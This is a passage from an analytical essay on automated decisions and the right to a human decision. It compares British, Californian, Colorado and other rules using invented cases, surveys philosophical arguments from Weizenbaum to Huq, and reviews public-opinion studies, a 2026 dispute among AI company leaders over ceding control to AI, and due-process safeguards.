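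The old approach still applies to sensitive data. The amended British text of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), bars solely automated significant decisions based even partly on health, ethnicity or another special category of data, unless there is explicit consent or a basis in contract or law. If the bank relies on contract or law, it must also show a substantial public interest. So if its model uses what pharmacy purchases reveal about Ana's health, the bank faces much the same restriction in London as in Paris. The bank also can't fully automate the decision if it relies on one of the new legal grounds that the 2025 act created for purposes such as preventing crime.

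The British text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A minister can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful, which could settle the borderline version of Marek's job either way. The data protection regulator consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) read the draft as an attempt to enable automated decisions by organisations that can show they comply, without treating such decisions as inherently suspect.

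The California Privacy Protection Agency has rules for businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Human review takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, weighs it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that were already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

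Businesses must tell people that they use such software, and people can ask how it works. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) also describes a right to opt out, so if Ana lived in California, she could avoid the software before it refused her. But a business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will presumably choose this option, because hearing appeals costs less than running a second, human process for everyone who opts out.

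Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a lighter law before ever applying the original. The 2024 Act would have required companies to take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It can therefore apply even when a person has judged the case properly. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

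Under Colorado's amended AI law, people who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data about themselves and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, points out that the law exempts many of the industries likely to make such decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

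### Four decisions under each test

The tests cover different cases. The table applies one law of each type to four invented decisions, as if all the laws were in force in the same place.

| Decision | Discretion (Germany's section 35a) | Severity (Canada) | Named decision (EU platform rule) | Permission (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A council refuses a €200 hardship grant that it "may" award | A person must decide | Software can probably decide | Not covered | Software can decide, with human review on request if the effect is significant |
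| An immigration office cancels a residence permit because a fixed deadline has passed | Software can decide if a law permits it | A person must decide if the system scores above 50% | Not covered | Software can decide, with human review on request |
| A delivery app closes a courier's account | Not covered | Not covered | A person must decide | Software can decide, with human review on request |
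| A letting agent rejects a tenant | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Software can decide, with human review on request |

The German and Canadian rules bind only public bodies, so neither helps the courier or the tenant. The residence permit is the hardest case to place because losing it could upend someone's life, but a fixed deadline and a few simple data fields earn few points on the Canadian questionnaire, so the system might well end up at Level II. The European list of platform decisions omits the tenant's case. Britain's rule covers it because the rule applies to any significant decision based on personal data, but the tenant has to ask for the review, and by then the flat may have gone to someone else.

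## The view that some decisions must be made by people however accurate the machine

Most of the laws above treat a human decision-maker as protection against mistakes, a reason that weakens as machines improve. Another view holds that people should make some decisions even if a machine would get every one right. Philosophers call such views deontological because they judge an act by the duties it fulfils or breaks, not only by its results. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Human Control Over Autonomous Robots* describes how duty-based and results-based thinking conflict over AI in courts. Software might spare defendants a judge's biases, but on the duty-based view a human should still decide the case.

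### Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges

The best-known early statement of this view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had fled the Nazis. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how much people read into it. According to Bernhard Pörksen, Weizenbaum's critical attitude towards computers came from his own research.

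Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a fellow computer scientist's hostile review, repeated that he saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer could attain. But he thought this intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, reprints the central passage of Weizenbaum's book, where he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the underlying distinction between deciding, which a program can do because it is computation, and choosing, which takes judgment and can include emotions and other things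 that nobody can calculate.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into an informal argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language can't describe every part of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

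Buchanan objected that the first premise is hard to apply, since treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. There is also a gap before the conclusion, because sentencing might require empathy or might only require reaching the right sentence. Moor replied that only evidence can show how competently a computer judges, which assumes something closer to the latter.

Weizenbaum opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, as lobotomy had "cured" some mental disorders, partly because he believed patients would come to see themselves as objects. That belief is a prediction that evidence could overturn.

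Later writers have given more precise reasons, which are easier to assess when applied to a single case. Suppose a parole system refuses to release Leon, who has served eleven years, because it estimates a 40% chance that he will reoffend. Suppose also that the estimate is sound and that an experienced parole board would have refused him too.

### Respect

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a machine's decision can wrong someone like Leon even when it is correct. Applied to him, the argument is:

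1. Everyone deserves recognition as a moral equal, simply for being a person, and this matters most when a decision could change their life.
2. Recognising Leon in this sense takes someone who understands what more years in prison mean for him, and who accepts the refusal as their own judgment.
3. Software can't do that, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't.
4. So a refusal by software wrongs Leon, even if it is correct.

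The second step is what Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. This requires more than having someone to blame when things go wrong, since in Leon's case nothing has gone wrong.

However, officials often bear very little of this weight. A parole board might decide from a file in a few minutes without meeting the prisoner, and if the board gives Leon no recognition, replacing it with software takes none away. Weizenbaum partly answered this objection in a remark about surgeons. He wrote that a surgeon needs psychological distance to cut into a living body, but "somewhere in his inner being" should still see the patient as a whole person. By the same reasoning, a cold official is failing to see Leon as a whole person, which he could do and which Leon can demand of him, though nobody can demand it of a program.

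This answer works, but it makes the argument more demanding. It counts against decisions by Marek, the bank employee with ninety seconds and two buttons, as much as against decisions by the software. Susienka accepts something close to this, and doubts that adding a person with power to override the software would be enough. The argument therefore supports careful human decisions. If a state is willing to pay only for careless ones, respect gives it little reason to prefer them to accurate software.

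A second part of the case is weaker. Susienka writes that people deserve a judgment about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them, and that probabilities give no information about an individual. But a human board also generalises. If it thinks Leon is safer because he has a job waiting, it is relying on a belief that prisoners with jobs reoffend less. A board may be able to consider more facts specific to Leon, but that is an advantage in accuracy, so it doesn't show that people should decide however accurate the machine is.

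Susienka's argument appeals to dignity but is limited to high-stakes decisions, particularly those made by someone whose role, such as judge or doctor, already gives them a duty to the person affected. The likely areas are liberty, health and relationships, though she leaves the exact boundary to public debate. The argument covers Leon's parole and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. It does not cover a parking fine, and probably does not cover Ana's €8,000 loan, because a bank has no comparable duty of care towards an applicant. Susienka also accepts that someone from a group with a history of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she would let them have one. She therefore defends a right to a human decision that people can waive, rather than a ban on AI decisions.

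### Responsibility

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had a different worry, that with many large government and military programs "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", so nobody has a basis for challenging it. When Weizenbaum's father wanted to end an argument, he would say "it is written", but his son could still read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The programs had no such author, because teams had patched them together over years and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use.

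The philosopher Scott Robbins has turned this kind of worry into a rule about what to delegate. In Leon's case it becomes:

1. Leon is entitled to know why he must stay in prison, from someone who can answer for the reasons.
2. Software can't answer for anything, and if nobody understands how it reached its output, nobody else can give its reasons either.
3. So decisions that require an explanation should not go to such software.

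Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, interviewed Robbins in January 2021, a week after the Dutch government resigned over a child benefit scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Robbins gives an accusation of fraud as one example of a decision that needs an explanation.

The Dutch case also suggests the objection that institutions can answer for machines. Ministers already answer for thousands of clerks they have never met, and by resigning, the whole cabinet accepted blame about as fully as an institution can. But a cabinet can resign and the state can pay compensation without anyone finding out why the tax office thought a parent had committed fraud.

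That reply shows that people need explanations, which is not quite the same as needing a human to decide. HMRC's 12-week rule for Child Benefit was easy to explain, and a claimant could answer that she had come home by ferry. A camera that issues parking fines is as easy to explain. The argument from responsibility therefore applies to opaque models, even for an accusation involving only €50, but barely applies to fixed rules, even when someone loses a great deal because of them.

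Robbins's *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) sets a different limit, holding that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all. A description such as "away for 14 weeks" can be checked against the facts, but there is no comparable fact against which to check evaluations such as "suspicious" or "deserving". Leon's refusal combines a prediction about whether he would reoffend with an evaluation that 40% is too high. Statistics on released prisoners can show whether such predictions are reliable, but not whether 40% is too high. One could reply that people made this evaluation when they set the threshold, and that the software merely applied it. I think defenders and critics of this argument mainly disagree about whether a judgment made in advance about everyone counts as a judgment about Leon.

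### Mercy and individual justice

Aristotle pointed out that laws are general and will sometimes give the wrong result in cases their makers did not foresee. Suppose the model counted against Leon that he once broke a curfew on temporary release, and he did so to reach the hospital where his mother was dying. The argument from individual justice is:

1. Any general rule or statistical pattern will fit some people badly, for reasons nobody anticipated.
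2. Justice requires someone who can notice this and depart from the rule.
3. Software only applies rules that people wrote or patterns from other people's cases.
4. So where unforeseen circumstances could matter, a person should judge.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defended a version of this view in a 2022 article on human judgment in algorithmic decisions. He treats individual justice, the assessment of each case on its own merits, as a reason for human involvement that better statistics would not remove. The philosopher John Tasioulas, discussing the rule of law in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), argues that how an authority reaches a decision matters as well as the result. He worries about losing judges who can take responsibility for their decisions and share the condition of those they judge.

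The third premise applies better to a scoring formula than to a language model, which can read Leon's letter about his mother and respond to it. If the model's responses were as apt as a good judge's, the argument would have to rely on respect instead. Mercy may only be meaningful when the person granting it understands what they are forgiving.

An older complaint is that people grant mercy unevenly. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, imagined a computer that always gives the same answer to the same facts. He ruled out programs that simulate judicial discretion, and joked that adding a random-number generator could imitate it. If 1,000 prisoners with identical records go before two parole boards, 500 to each, and one board releases 60% while the other releases 30%, then 150 people stay in prison because of which board heard their case. If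 the boards' leniency also depends on race or accent, the result is worse than random.

Defenders of discretion can answer that written reasons and appeals reduce such gaps, while a rule without exceptions would always treat Leon's hospital visit like any other breach. Binns acknowledges that individual justice conflicts with consistency. I don't see a general way to settle that conflict, because the right balance depends on how often unusual circumstances matter and how erratic the officials are.

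Mercy also gives a reason for a person to consider a case only when the software would refuse release, as with Leon, and not when it would grant it. It is the only one of these arguments that clearly applies to the parking fine, since a driver may have stopped illegally to help someone after a crash. An appeal is usually enough for a fine because the council can return the money, but a person has to consider Leon's case before he is refused because he can't get the extra year back.

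### Legitimate authority

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher uses the word algocracy for government by algorithm. His 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy* makes an argument about public power:

1. Public decisions that bind people are legitimate only if those people can, to some degree, take part in them and understand them.
2. Complex algorithms leave less room for either.
3. So relying on them threatens legitimacy, even if the results are good.

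One objection is that people already live under rules they neither understand nor helped to make. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, and central banks set interest rates without a vote. If elected legislators can give power to experts, they can presumably authorize software to make decisions too, and German law requires such authorization before an authority automates a decision. But legislators who approve a model that finds its own criteria don't know what rules they have approved, as they would with a 12-week limit. The French limit on algorithms that revise their own rules reflects a similar concern. Weizenbaum also warned that such systems become hard to change because nobody understands them well enough to do so safely.

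People who apply a law can also notice that it is a bad one. Susienka discusses the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's claim that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries have refused to convict under laws they thought unjust, and some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. Software that applied laws perfectly would prevent such refusals. It would also prevent officials from obstructing good laws, so the strength of this argument depends on the laws and the officials.

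Kozlovski (2023) argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that whether people should keep a choice depends on whether the values involved share a common scale, not on how high the stakes are. People already let software make high-stakes decisions, such as trading stocks and assessing bank loans.

Kozlovski, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, gives the example of choosing between working as a musician and as an accountant. Suppose neither job seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. So neither job is better, but they aren't equal either, and the person has to commit to one kind of life. Kozlovski thinks societies face the same kind of choice when they decide whether scarce medical care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

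This is the view's best answer to the promise of accurate machines, because no machine can be more accurate about a question that has no single right answer. But it protects a different thing from the respect argument. How much risk to the public justifies keeping a man in prison is a hard choice in this sense, but it's a choice about the threshold. A legislature could debate that threshold and set it at 35%, and software could then refuse Leon without making any hard choice. Danaher's argument likewise concerns decisions by public authorities, so it has little bearing on Ana's bank, and it is more relevant to who writes the criteria than to who signs each refusal.

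### Whether the public objects on principle

People's resistance to machine decisions should fade as the machines improve if they mainly expect mistakes, but not if they object on principle. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in nine studies for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), using scenarios from driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants preferred human decision-makers even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion was associated with a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert, showed some promise for reducing the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

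Courts are a harder test because lawyers often value the hearing itself. In Axios's *Can judging be automated?* (2018), law professor Ian Kerr said that "the process is the point of the exercise". Daily Journal's *Algorithms and the Persuadable Judge* argues that feeling able to affect the court's decision is near the heart of due process, and that algorithms don't serve it.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. The proceedings varied in whether there was a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret. Participants rated the human judge as fairer, but a hearing before the AI judge and a more interpretable decision each narrowed the gap. The human judge's advantage seemed to come more from expectations of accuracy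 and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective. This suggests that the public may not share the argument from respect.

The largest of these surveys covers jobs instead of single decisions. For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated some of them twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the share of occupations the public would automate rose from 30% to 58%. The researchers also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Better performance made no difference for some jobs, including clergy,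 childcare workers and therapists.

| Result | AI at the time | Imagined better, cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| Support for replacing people | 30% of occupations | 58% of occupations |
| Support for AI as an aid | 94% | nearly 96% |

The figures on AI as an aid come from SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), which also reports that people feel strong moral repugnance towards automating about 12% of occupations.

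Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their main figures support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. At first, 70% of occupations lacked public support for automation. When participants were told to assume the AI was better, that share fell by 28 percentage points, which left three fifths of those occupations still without support. Some of the remaining resistance may be mild ambivalence, which would fit with the much smaller figure for repugnance. Closer to the decisions at issue here, the Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people reject its use on moral grounds. Even so, supporting the automation of a job is different from accepting a machine's accusation against oneself.

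Other surveys also find that trust and acceptance go together. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked about everyday and work tasks and found average trust of 3.02 for AI agents alone, 3.41 for human workers and 3.43 for teams of both. Each extra point of trust in AI was correlated with about half a point more desire for automation on a five-point scale. The tasks were things like travel and communication, where the person delegating usually bears the consequences. The public may also be less attached to human political rule than Danaher's argument suggests. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and reads it as a sign of how far trust between people has fallen.

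Some people object to AI whatever the consequences. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues in which people one standard deviation higher in moral opposition to AI used it 42% less. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) describes people who object regardless of consequences as a minority and accepts that their stance could be reasonable. An objection that doesn't depend on consequences can still be reasoned, since the same is true of every argument from duty. But these people tended to oppose AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, and an objection that broad can't explain why a machine may issue a parking fine but not refuse parole.

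## The view that whoever decides better should decide

Leon's case assumed that the software and the parole board would reach the same answer. Often they would disagree, and one would be wrong more often than the other. On the outcome-based view, the one that is wrong less often should decide. If software would keep fewer harmless people in prison without releasing more dangerous ones, then leaving the decision to a board would keep some people in prison needlessly, and on this view the board's more courteous treatment of prisoners doesn't make up for that.

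### Moor's demand for evidence

The philosopher James Moor set out this view carefully in 1979, in the paper that reprints Weizenbaum's passage on computer judges. Moor thought that only evidence could show whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision, and that nobody yet knew.

What counts as evidence of good judgment depends on the decision. Some decisions, such as which horse to bet on, have clear standards, so a tipster's record is enough and his reasons hardly matter. The standards for a professor's grades are fuzzy. Nobody can count how many grades were correct, so an assessor has to look at the reasons behind them. Moor thought computers could supply reasons too. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached a recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations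 acceptable, though they disagreed among themselves about some cases.

Moor then rejected some rules for keeping decisions away from computers, such as reserving for people the decisions they want to make or the ones they make better. He also rejected the rule that people must always be able to override the machine. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, he argued, it would be better to remove the override. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that an overseer be able to stop high-risk systems.

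The only decisions Moor would never leave to computers are which basic goals and values to hold, such as reducing suffering, and how to prioritize them. People judge every other decision by how well it serves those goals, so they would have no standard for judging a computer's choice of goals. People also remain responsible for asking how competent the computer is and how anyone knows. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when it has only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

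### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had been collecting this kind of evidence on predictions about people since the 1950s. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, a formula combines them. Meehl expected the formula to do better.

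Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later reviewed 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to expert judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10%. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well, which still favours the mechanical method if it is cheaper to run.

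These studies tested how well people and formulas combine facts, not how well they collect them. A formula can use an interviewer's ratings, so someone may still need to meet the claimant. The studies also covered only questions where researchers could find out who was right, so they don't show whether a formula is better at judging who deserves mercy.

Meehl knew that a person may have a fact the formula lacks. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. But people make such exceptions too often. In several studies, probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate, which matters because many laws require human reviewers.

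### How much of the error is noise

Part of the formula's advantage is that it gives the same answer to the same facts. Much of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case for algorithms in government rests on this consistency. In *Algorithms Eliminate Noise (and That Is Very Good)*, he defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", for example when an inspector is stricter on Monday than on Wednesday. Bias, by contrast, is error that goes in the same direction on average.

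Suppose a disabled claimant should get £100 a week for care. The file will go to one of four officials by chance, and they would award different amounts. A formula would always award the average of those four amounts.

| Who decides | Award | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | £60 | −£40 | 1,600 |
| Official B | £80 | −£20 | 400 |
| Official C | £100 | £0 | 0 |
| Official D | £120 | +£20 | 400 |
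| Average of the officials | £90 | −£10 | 600 |
| Formula | £90 | −£10 | 100 |

The officials are biased, since on average they award £10 too little, and the formula has exactly the same bias. But the typical miss, ignoring its direction, falls from £20 to £10. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight and splits the total neatly:

average squared error = bias² + variance = 10² + 500 = 600.

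The formula removes the variance of 500, which is the noise, and leaves the 100. The agency spends the same as before, and no claimant gets £40 too little because of who handled the file.

Someone still has to find such a formula, but that may not be hard. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinicians' own diagnoses and found that the formulas were generally slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

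Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, adds that algorithms can also reduce some biases because they don't use mental shortcuts. This is less certain than the claim that they remove noise. Using one formula is enough to remove noise, but any reduction in bias depends on the algorithm's design.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If the evidence favours machines for some decisions, a right to have a human make them needs another justification. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for one in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and doesn't find it. He focuses on governments' use of machine learning to assign benefits and burdens.

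Huq first asks what a right to a human decision could mean. People choose a model's design, its training data and what it predicts, so every machine decision already involves people. The right must therefore require human judgment at a particular time, after the software has classified someone. He then asks why the timing should matter.

Accuracy doesn't justify a right to a human decision, because machines often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than people on tasks both can do. The affected person's wish to take part in the decision doesn't justify it either. A human decision may not spare that person humiliation, since a rushed official who looks through someone's failings may humiliate them more than software would. Mercy can't support the right because nobody is entitled to mercy.

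A better reason is that people know things about their own cases. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. Nobody discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that this is troubling, but thinks the remedy should be a better system. If the background check matches people to the wrong records, correcting Taylor's case does not help the next applicant. And where the law fixes in advance which facts count, an applicant's other reasons may be irrelevant to any decision-maker.

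Some people object that software judges them by statistics about others. Huq sees no general reason to prefer evidence about the individual when making predictions, but he is more cautious about blame for past acts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the actual colour, but the owner, who is out and assumes the screen is blue because it usually is, does not. Similarly, a fraud score based only on a claimant's age and address would be the same whether or not she had cheated, so punishing her because of it would give her no reason to stay honest.

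This exception covers more of the decisions in this report than Huq allows. He plays it down because most government uses of machine learning in 2020 made predictions, and because deterrence is more the state's concern than the claimant's. But an accusation of benefit fraud is about the past, and the accused person surely has an interest in evidence that would have cleared her if she was honest.

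Huq also considers that machine decisions may increase the power of governments and large companies over individuals, or make officials complacent. He takes the first worry seriously, but doubts that individuals can correct an imbalance of power by each asking for a human decision. Auditing the system or breaking up concentrated power addresses the problem more directly.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves much of the detail to later work. Under this right, Taylor's complaint would be that the agency used a bad tool, and a successful complaint could protect other applicants too. But if a good tool made a mistake in someone's case, that person would have no complaint of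 this kind. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

### When insisting on a person does harm

If the machine decides better, preferring a human harms people. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used machine learning to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under community pressure and went back to human choices, which found such pipes at a far lower rate. The change hurt residents with bad pipes. Digging up a pipe shows whether the prediction was right, which is about as clear a standard as Moor could want.

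Even a right of appeal can do harm. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades and persuade human reviewers to raise grades that were correct. In an invented example, a good tool refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 900 of them rightly. Twenty of the 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 12 succeed. Ninety of the rightly refused claimants also appeal, and the reviewers wrongly pay 18 of them. Errors rise from 100 to 106, made up of 88 wrongful refusals and 18 wrongful payments.

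But this treats the two errors as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, appeals reduce the harm from 200 units to 194. The result also depends on the tool being accurate. In the earlier benefits example, 73% of the people flagged were honest, so appeals would correct far more errors than they created.

### Who decides what "better" means

That factor of two is a value judgment, and no record of past decisions contains it. Moor leaves the choice of basic values to people, but an agency that agrees to reduce suffering must still decide how many honest families it may cut off to stop one fraud. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) presses this point against Moor's conclusion in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, arguing that people can't keep the choice of values away from computers because values are intertwined with how computers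 decide.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, make a related objection to the whole comparison. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the decision itself. If an agency replaces the question "does this person need help at home?" with a score for how far the person can walk, the software may predict the score very accurately without establishing whether the person needs help.

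Defenders of the view can reply that officials make the same value judgments without writing them down. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat human procedures as algorithms too, and ask which kind works better in each case. A good reason to make the trade-off explicit with a threshold is that a legislature can then see how many wrongful refusals it is accepting, provided the agency publishes the threshold and the error rates.

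Huq concedes more, and would not use machines where there is no measurable target, as perhaps in evaluating teachers. He also would not use them for decisions with an ethical component, which he thought machines could not make in the foreseeable future. That limit looks less secure than it did in 2020, because language models can now discuss ethical questions fluently. But their answers are still hard to check, because people disagree about which ones are right. Many adverse decisions include some ethical judgment, so the concession leaves the outcome-based view strongest for factual questions and predictions.

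### Shared errors and old injustice

Removing noise can also leave a minority worse off. Suppose 100 people make valid claims, 90 for a common illness and ten for a rare one. Seven in ten officials would approve the common claims, but only three in ten would approve the rare ones. On average, the officials wrongly refuse 27 common claims and seven rare ones, 34 in total. A formula that always does what most officials would do reduces the total to ten, but it refuses everyone with the rare illness.

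Errors fall from 34 to 10, which is a large improvement. But the error count doesn't show that everyone with the rare illness now loses, or that applying again can't help them, whereas before they might have reached a more sympathetic official.

Huq, like Hedden and Raghavan, answers that a single system is easier to correct. In the example, one new rule for the rare illness would fix all ten cases. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and ten refusals in a hundred may look normal. Huq also points out that agencies may have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected.

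Historical data raise a similar problem. Sunstein accepts that discrimination can affect both a model's inputs and the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom are committing fraud. Officials distrust the first district, so they check random samples of 400 claimants there and 100 in the second. They find 20 frauds in the first district and five in the second. A model trained on known frauds per claimant will rate the first district four times as risky, although the true rates are the same.

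Sunstein replies that a properly constructed algorithm can still reduce discrimination. Here the builders could divide the frauds found by the number of checks, which gives 5% in both districts. That is an advantage over officials who simply feel that the first district is dishonest. But if the officials had chosen whom to check based on suspicion, the division wouldn't be reliable, and the agency would need to check some people at random. Sunstein's reply therefore holds only once an agency collects the right data.

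### The AI companies' dispute of November 2026

The argument recently became a public dispute about much more powerful systems. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that many people at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, led by Dario Amodei, thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Mills, Amodei and others reasoned, much as Moor did in his driving example, that once AI demonstrably protects people better than any person could, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also reported his view that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide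 less well than AI would, which clearly departs from judging only by outcomes.

Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had meanwhile spoken in favor of human control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often done so too, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the account the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He did not address his earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports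 that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

In his reply, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, about which he has mixed views. Refusing someone a benefit has elements of both, because software that handles a claim from start to finish completes a task and also exercises the state's power over the claimant.

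## The view that the right to challenge a decision matters most

Suppose an American state's software ends Rosa's disability benefit of $900 a month because its records show that she can walk 200 metres, which she can do only on good days. Whether a person or a program made the decision may matter less to her than whether she can find out the reason, answer it and get the payment back before she misses her rent. Many lawyers who write about automation take this view, which allows full delegation as long as Rosa can contest the decision in this way.

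Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that the Constitution's Due Process Clause already requires much of American government to let people challenge its decisions. The clause bars the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, and courts treat an existing welfare benefit as a kind of property.

### What Rosa needs in order to object

First, she needs notice of when her payment will stop and how she can object. Without it, she might discover the decision only when her card fails in a shop. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that benefit systems in California and Texas ended people's payments without warning.

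Notice of a decision is little use without an explanation. If Rosa knows only that she is "no longer eligible", she can't tell which mistake to correct. Once she knows about the 200 metres, she can ask her doctor for a letter about the bad days.

A hearing in front of a person lets people raise facts that a form had no space for, and it helps those who argue badly on paper. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments, partly because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't afford professional help. A hearing can also introduce mistakes, as in the grade appeals that Huq imagines in Psyche.

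Rosa can have a clear letter, a full explanation and a sympathetic judge, and still lose her flat if she can't pay the rent during a ten-month wait for the hearing. Suspending the decision during the appeal prevents that, because the payments to her continue until someone has ruled. But suspension doesn't help people who never had the thing they asked for. If the bank suspends its refusal of Ana's loan, she still has no loan, so she needs a fast answer instead.

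### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

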